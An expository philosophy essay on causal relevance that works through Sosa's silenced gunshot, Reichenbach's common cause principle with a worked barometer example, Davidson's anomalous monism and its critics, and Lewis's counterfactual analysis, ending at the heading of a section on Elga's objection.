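# The silencer problem: which properties of a cause make the difference and which only come along with it

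## The gunshot, the silencer and the barometer

In the philosophy of causation, a property of a cause is causally relevant to an effect when the cause produces the effect because it has that property. Most causes also have many properties that contribute nothing. Raymont (1999), in *An Idle Threat*, gives the example of a red brick that breaks a window, where the brick's mass and velocity matter but its redness does not. Two people can agree that one event caused another and still disagree about which of the cause's properties mattered, and philosophers have proposed several incompatible accounts of what makes a property causally relevant. The dispute developed mostly in the philosophy of mind, over whether a desire moves the body because it is a desire. Researchers who study neural networks now face a version of it when they ask which of a network's internal features matter to its output.

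One of the standard examples comes from a 1984 paper on mind and body by Ernest Sosa, in a passage that Šuster (2001) quotes at length in *Semifactuals and Epiphenomenalism*. A gun goes off and the shot kills someone. The shot is a loud noise, so a loud noise killed the victim. Sosa accepts this "in a certain sense", but he adds that the noise killed as a shot, not as a loud noise. His evidence is that the shot would still have killed the victim if the gun had had a silencer. The difficulty has no settled name, and "the silencer problem" is only a convenient label.

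Sosa used the gunshot as an analogy. Suppose a man reaches out his hand because of an event in his brain, and that event is his sudden desire to quench his thirst. His desire then caused the reaching, but Sosa argued that it did not do so as a desire. His argument assumes that no strict laws cover mental events as mental, which he took from Donald Davidson, whom he was criticising. If the event had been the same sort of neural event but not a desire, the hand would still have moved. Being a desire would then have as little to do with the movement as the shot's loudness has to do with the death. Hardly anyone disputes the verdict on the gun, but the verdict on the desire is disputed, and it depends on an assumption about laws that is easy to forget when the gunshot example is cited on its own.

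Fred Dretske used the example of a soprano to make the same point about meaning. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes his 1988 remark that "A soprano's upper-register supplications may shatter glass," but what she is pleading for is irrelevant to the shattering. The pitch and amplitude of the sound break the glass, and would do so even if the words meant something else or nothing at all. Dretske did not think meaning was always causally irrelevant. He thought any theory of meaning that made it so should be rejected at the outset, so the soprano illustrates a result that a good theory of belief and desire has to avoid.

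### Events, properties and "in virtue of"

In this debate, an event is a particular happening at a place and time, such as one gunshot. A property can recur in different things, as orange does in a pumpkin and a squash (an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*). One event can also have several properties. In another example from the entry, Alice sneezes, and her sneeze is both a loud noise and an emission of a virus. Bob catches her cold. If the noise and the emission are one event, then the loud noise gave Bob his cold, though only its being an emission of a virus was relevant to his falling ill. The entry reserves "efficacy" for events and "relevance" for properties. The distinction is useful because "her desire caused it" and "its being a desire mattered" sound so alike that an argument can move from one to the other without anyone noticing.

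A property of a cause can also be relevant to one thing and irrelevant to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) describes a square paperweight dropping into soft clay. The paperweight's shape is relevant to the shape of the dent and its mass to the depth, while its colour and price are relevant to neither. Likewise, the loudness of Alice's sneeze is irrelevant to Bob's cold but would be relevant to whether a baby asleep in the next room wakes up. So the question "is loudness causally relevant?" is incomplete unless it specifies a cause, an effect and a property of each.

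Philosophers usually mark the relation with the phrase "in virtue of", or with the Latin "qua", meaning "as". The shot killed in virtue of the bullet's speed and path, not qua loud. Neither expression explains the relation by itself. After working through several attempts to define it, Raymont concluded that causal relevance is just a kind of explanatory relevance, which depends partly on what someone is trying to explain. Davidson went further and denied that events cause things in virtue of their properties at all. Most others in the debate think the relation is real and want a way to detect it.

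The obvious test is whether the effect would have occurred without the property. Šuster puts it as an "even if" sentence. "Even if the sounds had meant nothing, the glass would still have shattered" is true, so the meaning is irrelevant. The corresponding sentence about a different amplitude and frequency is false, so those properties are relevant. The same reasoning shows that a banana peel's slipperiness is relevant when someone steps on it and falls, and its yellowness is not. Sosa uses this reasoning when he imagines the silencer.

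The test is rough. It doesn't specify what the event would be like without the property, and a slightly different amplitude would presumably have broken the glass too. It can also go wrong when two things regularly occur together. Suppose a fire gives off heat and smoke, and the heat melts a piece of wax nearby. If we reason that without the smoke there would have been no fire, and so no heat to melt the wax, the smoke counts as relevant. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry uses this case to argue that such dependence is not enough for causal relevance. The suspect step infers a change in the cause from a supposed change in its effect, which philosophers call backtracking. David Lewis, who analysed causation in terms of what would have happened without the cause, ruled that step out. An older way of handling the case uses probabilities.

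### Reichenbach's common cause principle

Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of physics and probability, stated the common cause principle in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956, three years after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets it out as follows. Suppose that two events A and B occur together more often than they would by chance, so that P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B). Then A causes B, or B causes A, or some earlier factor C causes both. If C is a common cause, it has to meet four conditions, where P(A | C) means the probability of A given C:

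- P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)
- P(A and B | not-C) = P(A | not-C) × P(B | not-C)
- P(A | C) > P(A | not-C)
- P(B | C) > P(B | not-C)

The two equations express what Reichenbach called screening off. C screens off A from B when, once C is known, A gives no further information about B; the second equation makes the same demand of C's absence. The two inequalities require that C make both A and B more likely. Together the four conditions entail the original correlation, and a little algebra gives its exact size. The amount by which P(A and B) exceeds P(A) × P(B) is

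P(C) × P(not-C) × [P(A | C) − P(A | not-C)] × [P(B | C) − P(B | not-C)].

All of it comes from C's influence on A and C's influence on B. If either influence were zero, the correlation would vanish.

The usual illustration is a barometer. Its mercury drops, and a storm often follows, but nobody thinks that one barometer affects the weather. A drop in atmospheric pressure causes both. Suppose that pressure is low on a given day with probability 0.3. The barometer falls with probability 0.95 if pressure is low and 0.05 if it is not. A storm comes with probability 0.8 if pressure is low and 0.1 if it is not, whatever the barometer does. Over 2,000 typical days the figures would be these:

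| Pressure | Barometer | Days | Days with a storm | Probability of a storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Falls | 570 | 456 | 0.8 |
| Low | Does not fall | 30 | 24 | 0.8 |
| Not low | Falls | 70 | 7 | 0.1 |
| Not low | Does not fall | 1,330 | 133 | 0.1 |

For someone who can see only the barometer, it is a very useful predictor of storms. Storms occur on 463 of the 640 days when it falls, a probability of about 0.72, and on 157 of the 1,360 days when it does not, a probability of about 0.12. A storm is therefore about six times as likely when the barometer falls. Once the same person learns that pressure is low, the barometer reading no longer helps predict a storm, because the chance is 0.8 both when the barometer has fallen and on the thirty days when it has stuck. The barometer predicts storms only because 570 of the 640 days on which it falls are days of low pressure.

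This example stipulates the screening off by making the storm probabilities depend on pressure alone. A meteorologist would have to look for it in real records, and finding it would not quite prove the causal story. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*, some common causes fail Reichenbach's conditions, and some factors meet them without being common causes. Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory whose process yields a useful chemical with probability 0.8 and releases a pollutant whenever it does. When the process is running, the chemical and pollutant occur together with probability 0.8, but independence would require 0.64, so their common cause does not screen them off from each other. Clark Glymour replied that no such factory exists. That is a fair answer if the principle is a generalisation about the actual world,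 but a weak one if the principle is meant to follow from the concept of a cause. Entangled particles in quantum mechanics are the more serious exception. The principle is a good guide for barometers and guns, though it falls short of a definition.

Another limit of the principle is that it supports conclusions about what generally produces a pattern but does not establish what happened on one occasion, and Sosa's question is about a single shot. Reichenbach's own example was a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. If the food is tainted on one night in ten, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 when it is tainted and 0.1 when it is not, both are ill on 7.3 per cent of nights, against 2.9 per cent if their illnesses were unconnected. But on a particular night when both are ill, the probability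 that the food was tainted is only about 0.88.

### Three structures

One could object that the shot's loudness, the barometer's fall and the thirsty man's desire each only accompany whatever produces the effect. But the three cases have different structures, so an argument that works for one can fail for another.

Sosa describes the gunshot as a single event with two properties, its loudness and the speed and direction that make it lethal. Neither property causes the other, and each can occur without the other, since a silenced shot can kill and a blank cartridge makes a loud bang without firing a bullet.

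The drop in a barometer's mercury and the storm are separate events with a common cause. Hugh Elliot, an early defender of the view that the mind causes nothing, pictured the mind this way in 1912, in a story that Raymont quotes. A screen hides a hammer and an anvil, and a light throws their shadows on a wall. Whenever the shadows meet there is a clang, and an observer who sees only the wall concludes that the hammer's shadow made the sound by striking the anvil's. T. H. Huxley had similarly described the will in 1874 as a by-product of the bodily changes that really produce the action.

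Philosophers use the word "epiphenomenalism" for two different views, which has helped to blur the difference between the barometer and the gunshot. For Huxley, mental events were extra events alongside the physical ones. In 1925 C. D. Broad described another possibility, in which the same event has both physiological and mental characteristics but has its effects only because of the physiological ones. George Santayana had held something close to this as early as 1906. On this second view, the mental event is a cause, but its being mental makes no difference to what it causes, so it resembles Sosa's gunshot rather than Elliot's shadow.

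The desire and the neural state may be related in another way, as a property and its realiser. A realiser is the lower-level property by which a higher-level property is present in a given case. *Mental Causation by Counterfactual Dependence* gives a toy example using pictures made of dots on a three-by-three grid, some of which look the same after a half turn. Each cell either has a dot or lacks one, so there are 512 possible pictures, and 32 of them have this symmetry. If a picture has dots in just the four corners, that arrangement is the realiser of its symmetry. Many philosophers think of pain in the same way, since a human being and an octopus might both be in pain through very different physical states.

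Symmetry supervenes on the arrangement of dots. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* says that one set of properties supervenes on another when there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. This weakens the comparison with the gun, because a gunsmith can remove the loudness without changing the bullet, but nobody can remove the symmetry without changing the arrangement of dots. If being a desire supervenes on the neural facts in the same way, then Sosa's supposition, that the neural event stays just as it was while ceasing to be a desire, is impossible. Šuster, who sympathises with Sosa's side, concedes that the assumption is controversial. Anyone who finds the gunshot a convincing model for the desire has therefore taken a position on how mind and brain are related, perhaps without noticing.

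Reichenbach's principle does not carry over to realisers either, because it concerns distinct events. The corner-dot arrangement and the symmetry always occur together in the corner-dot picture, but it would be a mistake to look for an earlier cause that screens one off from the other. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on the principle illustrates this with typing. Nobody types "Lewis" without typing the letters L-e-w, but typing those letters is part of typing the name, not a cause of it.

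### One event or two

The gunshot may not be a single event, though Sosa's passage assumes that the loud noise is the shot. Burning powder drives the bullet down the barrel, and the gas that bursts out behind it makes the bang. The bang spreads from the muzzle in all directions, while the bullet travels along a single line to the victim. If the bang and the bullet's flight are separate events, the gunshot has the same structure as the barometer case. The burning powder corresponds to the low pressure, the bang to the falling mercury, and the bullet's flight, which ends in the death, to the storm. A silencer is then like a jammed barometer, because it suppresses one effect and leaves the other unchanged. On this view, the statement that the loud noise killed the victim, which Sosa was willing to accept in a sense, is plainly false.

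Whether to count this way depends on what an event is, and the theories disagree. *The Constitution of Events* (Jones 2013) uses the standard example of Caesar's death. For Davidson, "the stabbing of Caesar" and "the killing of Caesar" are two descriptions of one event. For Jaegwon Kim, who took an event to be an object's having a property at a time, they are two events. Davidson later identified events by their location in space and time (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Events*), and by that criterion the bang and the flight are different events because they occupy different places. On Kim's view, the shot's being loud and its being fast would be two events even if they occupied exactly the same place and time, so every question about which property mattered becomes a question about which event was the cause.

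That is tidy, but Jonathan Bennett objects in *What Events Are* that, on Kim's view, a sparrow that fell to the ground would have suffered many falls at once, some of them irregular and some not. Jones is satisfied with neither account. Like Kim, Jones counts two events, but where Kim relates them by supervenience, Jones proposes that the stabbing comes to constitute the killing when it happens in the right circumstances. The loudness is irrelevant to the death on any of these views, but the choice between them affects how one can show this. If the firing and the bang are two events, one can use Reichenbach's apparatus to ask whether the firing screens off the bang from the death. If they are one event, there is no second event to screen off, and one needs a test for properties instead.

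Dretske's soprano example is harder to split into two events. Her note has a pitch and a meaning, but the meaning is not a separate occurrence from the vibration of the air. Likewise, the brick's redness is not a separate occurrence from its flight. For anyone who does not share Kim's theory of events, these are clearer examples of one event with two properties than the gunshot that made the problem famous.

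## Davidson's denial that properties do any causing, and the appeal to laws

Donald Davidson would have seen no need for a test for properties. He held that one event causes another however anyone describes the two. If the mayor drove Ed home and the mayor is Ed's sister, then his sister drove him home. So Davidson could agree with Sosa that a loud noise killed the victim. But "someone shot him" explains the death and "there was a loud noise" does not, even if both sentences report the same event. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Properties and Causal Relevance*, Davidson therefore separated causation, a relation between particular events, from explanation, which concerns events only under particular descriptions. On this view, what his critics call a causally relevant property is just something that a good explanation mentions.

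Nanay (2009), in *The Properties of Singular Causation*, quotes Davidson's example of the American invasion of Panama, which would have had the same consequences if nobody had named it "Operation Just Cause". By 1993 Davidson had explicitly denied that either mental or physical properties do any causing, although he is easy to read as holding that only physical ones do. "It is events that have the power to change things," he wrote, and he thought this power did not come from the fact that physicists can describe them.

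The separation also helped Davidson with a puzzle about reasons. Someone may have two good reasons for going to a party, to see an old friend and to avoid writing a report, and yet go for only one of them. Both would make sense of her going, but Davidson held that she went for the one that caused her to go. To explain an action, a reason must cause it and also make sense of it, which it can do only under a mental description.

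### Anomalous monism and the charge of idleness

In "Mental Events", a paper of 1970, Davidson combined this view of causation with three principles:

- Some mental events cause physical events, or have physical causes.
- Whenever one event causes another, the two fall under a strict law.
- No strict law predicts or explains mental events as mental.

A strict law has no exceptions and no qualification such as "other things being equal", though it may be probabilistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why Davidson expected to find strict laws only in physics. Someone who intends to raise her hand usually raises it, but not if a chunk of plaster falls from the ceiling and knocks her out. Psychological generalisations always have exceptions like this, caused by events that psychology doesn't cover. Nothing can interfere with the basic constituents of the world from outside, because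 everything else consists of them.

The principles look inconsistent because the first allows a desire to move a hand, while the other two seem to leave no law to cover the case. Davidson reconciled them by arguing that the desire must also have a physical description. A strict law covers the desire and the movement, but it cannot be stated in terms of desires, so it must apply to the desire under some description from physics. Any event with such a description is a physical event, so every mental event that interacts with the physical world is physical, although no strict laws connect mental kinds with physical kinds. Davidson called this position anomalous monism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* notes, he added a claim of supervenience to make clear that the mental still depends on the physical.

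The complaint that Davidson's view leaves mental properties with no causal role predates Sosa's gunshot example. Raymont traces it to Frederick Stoutland in 1976, Peter Hess in 1981 and Ted Honderich in 1982. Suppose a boy decides to light a room and flips the switch. His decision is a cause, which Davidson never denied. But the strict law that covers the decision and the movement of his finger mentions only physical properties. If events are causes because they fall under strict laws, then the event's being a decision seems to contribute as little to the movement as the loudness of the gunshot contributes to the victim's death.

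### Honderich's fruit

In Honderich's example, a piece of green fruit sits on a scale, and the pointer moves because of the fruit's weight, not its colour. He explained the difference by saying that a strict law connects the weight with the reading, while none connects the colour with it. He concluded that only properties that figure in strict laws are causally relevant. Anomalous monism holds that no mental property figures in a strict law, so Honderich's principle implies that all mental properties are causally irrelevant.

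Honderich's principle may not give the right result even for the fruit. A spring can jam or snap, and a customer can lean on the pan, so "heavier fruit moves the pointer further" is true only if nothing interferes, like the law about intending to raise a hand. Taken literally, the principle would therefore count the fruit's weight as irrelevant too, along with a bullet's speed. Honderich could reply that some deeper physical property of the fruit appears in a strict law, but then his example no longer supports the principle, because everyone's confidence that weight matters does not depend on whether that deeper law exists.

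The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* supplement on the topic makes two other replies. One, already made with the paperweight, is that relevance depends on the effect. The fruit's colour, for example, may catch a customer's eye. This is correct, but it does not by itself show that the desire is relevant. Honderich can specify the movement of the hand and ask his question again. Someone defending the desire's relevance then has to name some feature of that movement to which the desire is relevant, perhaps its being a reaching for a drink.

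The second reply is that Honderich moves too quickly from the properties an event needs to be a cause to the properties in virtue of which it causes things. Davidson agreed that every cause must have physical properties that fall under strict laws. But a person must have been born to be able to talk, and that does not explain the ability. Similarly, an event might need strict-law properties to be a cause even if those are not the only properties that account for its effects. This reply blocks Honderich's inference but does not establish that mental properties account for anything.

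### The silenced shot

Davidson answered Sosa's example in his 1993 essay "Thinking Causes". He accepted that a quiet shot with the same aim would no doubt have killed someone, but argued that both the shot and the death would have been different events. If "the shot" in Sosa's sentence refers to the loud shot that actually occurred, the sentence requires that same shot to have been quiet, which Davidson thought impossible.

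This depends on a claim about how different an event could have been while remaining the same event. Neither of Davidson's criteria for the identity of events supplies one. On his earlier criterion, events are identical when they have the same causes and effects, and on his later one, when they occur at the same place and time. We can use either criterion to count the shots that actually occurred, but not to determine whether one of those shots could have been a little quieter.

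Even if Davidson is right that the same shot could not have occurred without its noise, Sosa can restate his point by comparing different shots. A quiet shot that otherwise resembled the loud one would have led to a death, while an equally loud shot with a much slower bullet might not have. The contrast between loudness and speed therefore remains. Davidson himself had conceded that the quiet shot would have led to a death.

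Jaegwon Kim, Brian McLaughlin and Sosa replied in the same volume, and all three thought that Davidson had missed the point. They agreed that mental events have physical effects, but wanted to know whether they have them in virtue of being mental. Davidson had objected that this way of talking makes causation a relation between facts about events instead of between the events themselves. Kim and McLaughlin denied this, and they seem to be right. A piano outweighs a stool however anyone describes them, and it does so in virtue of their masses. The Panama example does not help Davidson either, because renaming an invasion leaves it unchanged, whereas fitting a silencer changes the shot itself and not just how it is described.

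Davidson also argued from supervenience that mental properties make a difference. If two events differ mentally, they must also differ physically, and physical differences affect what events cause. But the same argument applies to loudness. Two shots that differ in loudness also differ physically, and the difference may determine whether the neighbours wake up. It does not follow that loudness had anything to do with the death. Supervenience at most guarantees that a mental difference comes with a physical difference that affects something the event causes.

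Philosophers also dispute how strong Davidson's supervenience thesis can be. *A dilemma for anomalous monism* examines an objection usually credited to Kim. If the thesis is weak, and covers only events within a single possible world, it does not explain how the mental depends on the physical. If it is strong, and holds across possible worlds, it seems to bring back the psychophysical laws that Davidson rejected. The paper concludes that this dilemma is false but that a related one remains unresolved.

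Davidson's defenders think his critics have attributed to him a theory of properties that he never held. He wrote mostly about predicates and descriptions, and, like his teacher W. V. Quine, he distrusted talk of properties, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Donald Davidson* points out. *Anomalous Monism and the Causal Efficacy of the Mental* goes further, classifying him as a nominalist about predicates, someone who holds that a predicate can be true of an event without the event having a property as a further entity. If so, asking whether a desire moved the hand in virtue of being mental is like asking whether it did so in virtue of having a description in German. Nanay rejects this reading, arguing that hardly anyone would dispute a claim merely about predicates, while Davidson plainly meant his claim to be disputable. The defenders' view has some merit, and Marcelo Fischborn notes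 that philosophers increasingly doubt the old verdict that anomalous monism makes mental properties idle. But this reading only rewords the problem. Davidson still needs some account of why one true description of the soprano's note explains the broken glass and another does not.

### Relevance as a kind of explanation

Tim Crane argued in 1995 that if events do not cause things in virtue of their properties, Davidson cannot explain why some explanations are better than others by "invoking the efficacious features of reality". The brick's mass explains the broken window better than its redness does, and the obvious reason is that the brick broke the window because of its mass. Without that reason, Davidson has to treat the difference between the two explanations as a brute fact or as a fact about us.

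Raymont (2004), in *On Causal Relevance*, accepts Crane's criticism but still treats causal relevance as a kind of explanatory relevance. He had earlier argued that the concept was incoherent, because philosophers wanted a causally relevant property to be both a real ingredient of the cause and something that explains the effect however the property is described. No property can meet the second demand. For example, a brick's mass may be Ed's favourite property, but "the brick broke the window because of Ed's favourite property" explains nothing. On Raymont's later view, a property F of the cause is relevant to a property G of the effect only if the cause's being F explains the effect's being G under some description. The brick's mass meets this condition, even though it can also be described in ways that explain nothing.

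Arthur Sullivan, whom Raymont was answering, had objected that explanation is too subjective for this purpose, since medieval astronomers found many explanatory connections in their models of the heavens. Raymont replied that the astronomers were wrong, which would have been impossible if finding something explanatory were enough to make it explanatory. He also argued that properties need not compete. An event has its effects partly in virtue of when and where it happens, but nobody treats its time and place as additional causes. So a desire's neural properties might completely explain a movement, and its being a desire might also explain it, without there being two causes.

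Cynthia and Graham Macdonald had tried to reach a similar conclusion in 1986 without appealing to explanation. They argued that only instances of properties cause anything, and that one instance can belong to both a mental and a physical property. If the physical instance is a cause, so is the mental one. Stephen Yablo's counterexample, which Raymont's thesis reports, is a man of 165 pounds who steps on a scale that tips for anyone over 120. His weighing 165 pounds is also an instance of weighing more than 120 pounds and of weighing less than 180. The scale tips because he weighs more than 120 pounds, and surely not because he weighs less than 180. So a property can share an instance with a relevant property without being relevant itself. David Robb replied that the instance is relevant however anyone describes it, and that "because he weighs less than 180 pounds" is true but misleading.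 That seems hard to accept, because it also implies that the gunshot killed because it was loud, if the loudness and the lethal properties share an instance. The Macdonalds later accepted that they had shown only that mental events are causes, and in 1995 they added a separate account of explanatory relevance.

Raymont's condition gives the right result for the gunshot, but it is only a necessary condition, and it presupposes that we can already tell which properties explain the death. He says that good explanations rest on objective connections, involving either laws or facts about what would have happened otherwise, and both suggestions have had defenders.

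### Laws that allow exceptions

The law-based account is much more plausible if the laws need not be strict. Jerry Fodor proposed in 1989 that a property makes a difference if, in virtue of it, one event is "nomologically sufficient for the occurrence of another", where "nomologically" means "according to a law". The law can include an "other things being equal" clause. In a rough example of a psychological law, someone who wants something, believes that a certain action will get it and judges that action best will, other things being equal, intend to do it and then do it. Falling plaster does not refute this law, because other things are then not equal. When they are equal, Fodor argued, the wanting and believing suffice for the action, and that is all the causal relevance anyone could reasonably want for them. Gabriel Segal and Elliott Sober also defended the causal efficacy of mental content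 in 1991.

Fodor's proposal allows mental properties to be causally relevant and is compatible with Davidson's third principle, which rules out only strict laws. It also treats psychology like biology and geology, whose laws have exceptions, yet few people think a river's gradient is irrelevant to how fast it erodes its bed. The proposal handles many of the standard examples. A law connects a note's pitch and amplitude with the shattering of glass, but no law connects the note's meaning with the shattering. Similarly, laws connect a banana peel's slipperiness, but not its yellowness, with falls.

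The appeal to laws is less helpful when several laws apply to the same event. In an example of Nanay's, someone takes a sleeping pill and falls asleep. The event was the taking of a white pill, of a pill with a certain chemical composition, and of a pill that tends to cause sleep. General laws rule out the whiteness, but they don't settle whether the chemistry or the tendency makes the difference. One may accept that both do. Others suspect that the tendency only comes along with the chemistry. They suspect the same of desires and neurons, and this suspicion is the basis of Kim's argument that physical properties exclude mental ones.

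### The barometer as a test for laws

The barometer creates a more basic difficulty. Its fall is a reliable sign of a storm, and this regularity rests on the physics of mercury and weather. "When the barometer falls, a storm follows, other things being equal" therefore seems as good a law as Fodor's about wanting and believing. If the barometer works, nobody has tampered with it, and the other conditions for a storm are present, a fall guarantees low pressure and therefore a storm. The fall is then sufficient for the storm under the laws of nature, but it does nothing to produce it. Elliot's hammer is an even clearer case, because a clang follows every time the shadows meet.

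A defender of laws can answer that the account was meant only for properties of causes, and a barometer's fall does not cause a storm. While defending Davidson, Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer offered a definition that includes this restriction by requiring a strict law that events of the first kind *cause* events of the second. Adding the word "cause" to Fodor's more permissive laws would also exclude the barometer, provided we already know which events cause which.

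Appealing to laws would not show which of a single event's two properties makes the difference. Suppose an armourer fires 1,000 shots at a steel plate, half with a full powder charge and half with a reduced one. With a full charge, a shot is loud with probability 0.9 and pierces the plate with probability 0.8. With a reduced charge, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. For a given charge, whether a shot is loud makes no difference to its chance of piercing the plate. On average, 370 of the 550 loud shots will pierce it, or about 67 per cent, against 80 of the 450 quiet ones, or about 18 per cent. "Loud shots pierce the plate, other things being equal" is then a fairly dependable generalisation with a physical basis. If the noise and the shot are one event, as Sosa assumed, it is also true that loud shots *cause* holes in the plate, because each loud shot that pierces it is a cause of the hole.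 To exclude loudness, the law would have to be that shots cause holes because they are loud, and "because they are loud" is the relation that the account was supposed to define.

Reichenbach's notion of screening off suggests a test for relevance that does not use the word "cause", but the test excludes too much. A relevant property would have to help predict the effect even after we take the other properties of the cause into account. This excludes loudness, because once the armourer knows the charge, she learns nothing more about the hole from the noise. But imagine a machine that lights a lamp whenever someone feeds it a three-by-three picture that looks the same after a half turn. Anyone who knows exactly where the dots are can predict whether the lamp will light, and learning that the picture is symmetrical adds nothing. The test therefore counts symmetry as irrelevant, although symmetry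 is exactly what the machine detects.

The requirement would have to apply only to properties that can vary independently, as loudness and the size of the charge can. It could then rule out the loudness without ruling out the symmetry. But if being a desire supervenes on the state of the brain, the requirement could not be used to decide whether a desire is relevant to the movement of a hand, which is the case Sosa introduced the gun to illustrate.

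## Lewis's account: what would have happened without the cause

David Lewis thought that laws alone could not solve the barometer problem. Requiring causes to precede their effects does not help, because the barometer falls before the storm. In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2004) traced his alternative to David Hume's offhand remark about causes and effects that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed." According to Beebee (2022), in *The genesis of Lewis's counterfactual analysis of causation*, the claim that causation is closely connected to such conditionals is now one of the few that nearly all philosophers accept. Lewis spent almost thirty years turning this connection into a definition that handles barometers and loud shots, and he changed his mind several times along the way.

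### Dependence and chains of dependence

A counterfactual is a conditional about what would have happened if something had been otherwise. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, used counterfactuals to define causal dependence between two distinct events, c and e. The event e depends causally on c if both of these are true:

- If c had occurred, e would have occurred.
- If c had not occurred, e would not have occurred.

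Lewis counted the first condition as automatically true when both events happened, so only the second needs checking. If the victim would not have died without the shot, the death depends causally on the shot. For chance events, he required only that the effect would have been much less probable without the cause.

For Lewis, two different events are distinct only if they share no part and neither event's occurrence implies the other's. If cause and effect did not have to be distinct, speaking a sentence would be a cause of speaking it loudly, because nobody can speak a sentence loudly without speaking it.

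For Lewis, an event c is a cause of e if a chain of dependence connects them: e depends on c, or on some event d that depends on c, and so on for any number of steps. Lewis needed the chain because an effect may not depend directly on all of its causes. In preemption, for example, a backup would have produced the same effect if the actual cause had not occurred.

This definition counts a great many events as causes. In his *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986), Lewis imagined writing a strong letter of recommendation that gets someone a job. One of the people displaced as a result moves away, marries and has descendants, whose deaths would never have occurred without the letter. Lewis accepted that the letter was a cause of those deaths but denied that writing it killed anyone. He suggested that killing requires a causal connection that is comparatively insensitive to circumstances. Any of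 many small changes would have broken the chain from the letter to the deaths, whereas only something remarkable would save a man shot at point-blank range.

The definition also needs an account of what makes a counterfactual true. Lewis gave one in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. "If A were the case, C would be the case" is true if some world where A and C both hold is more similar overall to the actual world than any world where A holds and C does not. (If A is impossible, the counterfactual is true by default.) For example, "If the assassin had not fired, the victim would have lived" is true if some world with no shot and a living victim is more similar to ours than every world with no shot and a dead one. In some worlds without the shot, a falling tree kills the victim at that moment, but those worlds differ from ours more than they need to. Which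 counterfactuals are true therefore depends largely on what "similar overall" means, as the barometer example shows.

### If the barometer had not fallen

Would the pressure then have been normal and the storm absent? The argument for saying so has three steps:

1. If the barometer had not fallen, the pressure would not have been low, because a working barometer falls when the pressure does.
2. If the pressure had not been low, there would have been no storm.
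3. So if the barometer had not fallen, there would have been no storm.

If the conclusion were true, the barometer's fall would be a cause of the storm. The last step of the argument is invalid as it stands, because counterfactuals cannot always be chained together. Perhaps Ann would have stayed at home if the river had flooded, and would have finished her novel if she had stayed at home. It does not follow that she would have finished it if the river had flooded, because she would have been bailing out the kitchen. But the argument becomes valid if we replace its middle step with "if the barometer had not fallen and the pressure had not been low, there would have been no storm," which seems just as true.

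Lewis rejected the first step instead. He thought that if the barometer had not fallen, the pressure would still have been low, the barometer would have failed to register it, and the storm would have come anyway. The same answer explains why the low pressure does not depend on the barometer, and why the melting wax in the earlier example does not depend on the smoke.

Lewis thought backtracking was sometimes acceptable. *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (Lewis 1979) borrows an example about Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and then Jack would help. Lewis held that counterfactuals are vague enough to allow either reading in the right context. The phrase "would have to have been" often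 marks the backtracking reading. In judging causation, however, he held the earlier history fixed, even if that meant supposing that Jim somehow overcame his pride.

This could look like choosing whichever reading gives the right answer. So Lewis needed a reason why, in the nearest world where the barometer doesn't fall, it malfunctions rather than the weather being fine.

### A small breach of law

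The quickest way to get that result is to stipulate that the past stays exactly as it was until shortly before the supposed change, that the change happens as smoothly as possible, and that events then unfold by the actual laws. Lewis agreed that this rule works for most everyday cases, but he objected that it does not cover suppositions about no particular time, such as "if kangaroos had no tails." It also rules out time travel and other backward causation in advance, which he thought a definition should not do.

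Lewis wanted a standard of similarity that would favour the actual past without mentioning past or future. Kit Fine had raised an awkward case for any such standard. Suppose Richard Nixon had a connected, working nuclear button but never pressed it. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world where he presses it and some small fault stops the signal looks far more like ours than a world in ruins does.

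Lewis answered by comparing several worlds where Nixon presses the button. He assumed for the sake of argument that the laws are deterministic, so two worlds that obey them perfectly are either exactly alike at all times or never exactly alike. A world where Nixon presses the button must therefore either differ from ours throughout its past or break our laws somewhere. Lewis called such a breach a miracle, although it doesn't violate the laws of the world where it happens.

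| What happens | Breach of our laws | Match with our world |
|---|---|---|
| A few extra neurons fire, Nixon presses the button, and war follows | One small breach | Exact until just before he presses it |
| Nixon presses the button without any breach of law | None | Never exact |
| The neurons fire, he presses the button, and the signal vanishes in the wire | Two small breaches | Exact beforehand, approximate afterwards |
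| The neurons fire, he presses the button, and the signal and every trace of the act vanish | One small breach, then a large and varied one | Exact except for a short interval |

The world with the war has to come out closest. To get that result, Lewis ranked the considerations in this order:

1. Avoid large, widespread and varied breaches of law.
2. Make the region of exact match as large as possible.
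3. Avoid even small, local breaches of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate resemblance.

The ranking rules out the perfect cover-up because it takes a large miracle. Besides stopping the signal, the miracle would have to remove fingerprints, change Nixon's memories, replace the click on a tape recording and alter light that has already left through the window. The ranking also rules out the world with no breach of law, because that world never matches ours exactly. Where only the signal vanishes, the extra breach achieves only an approximate resemblance, which hardly counts. Lewis concluded that a small miracle is enough to make a world diverge from ours, but bringing the two back together takes a large one. He thought this difference explains why the future depends on the present and the past does not.

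By this ranking, the nearest world where the barometer doesn't fall is one where a tiny breach of law keeps the mercury from moving. That world matches ours exactly up to that moment, including the drop in pressure, so it still has the storm. A world with normal pressure would have to depart from ours earlier, giving up some of the exact match for no benefit.

Lewis recommended using the counterfactuals we already accept to find the right standard of similarity, so his ranking is not independent evidence that the pressure would have stayed low. He did not claim that the ranking matches what people ordinarily mean by similarity. It is appealing because one rule gives the answer about the pressure and many others, and derives the direction of time from facts about the world.

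### Elga's objection

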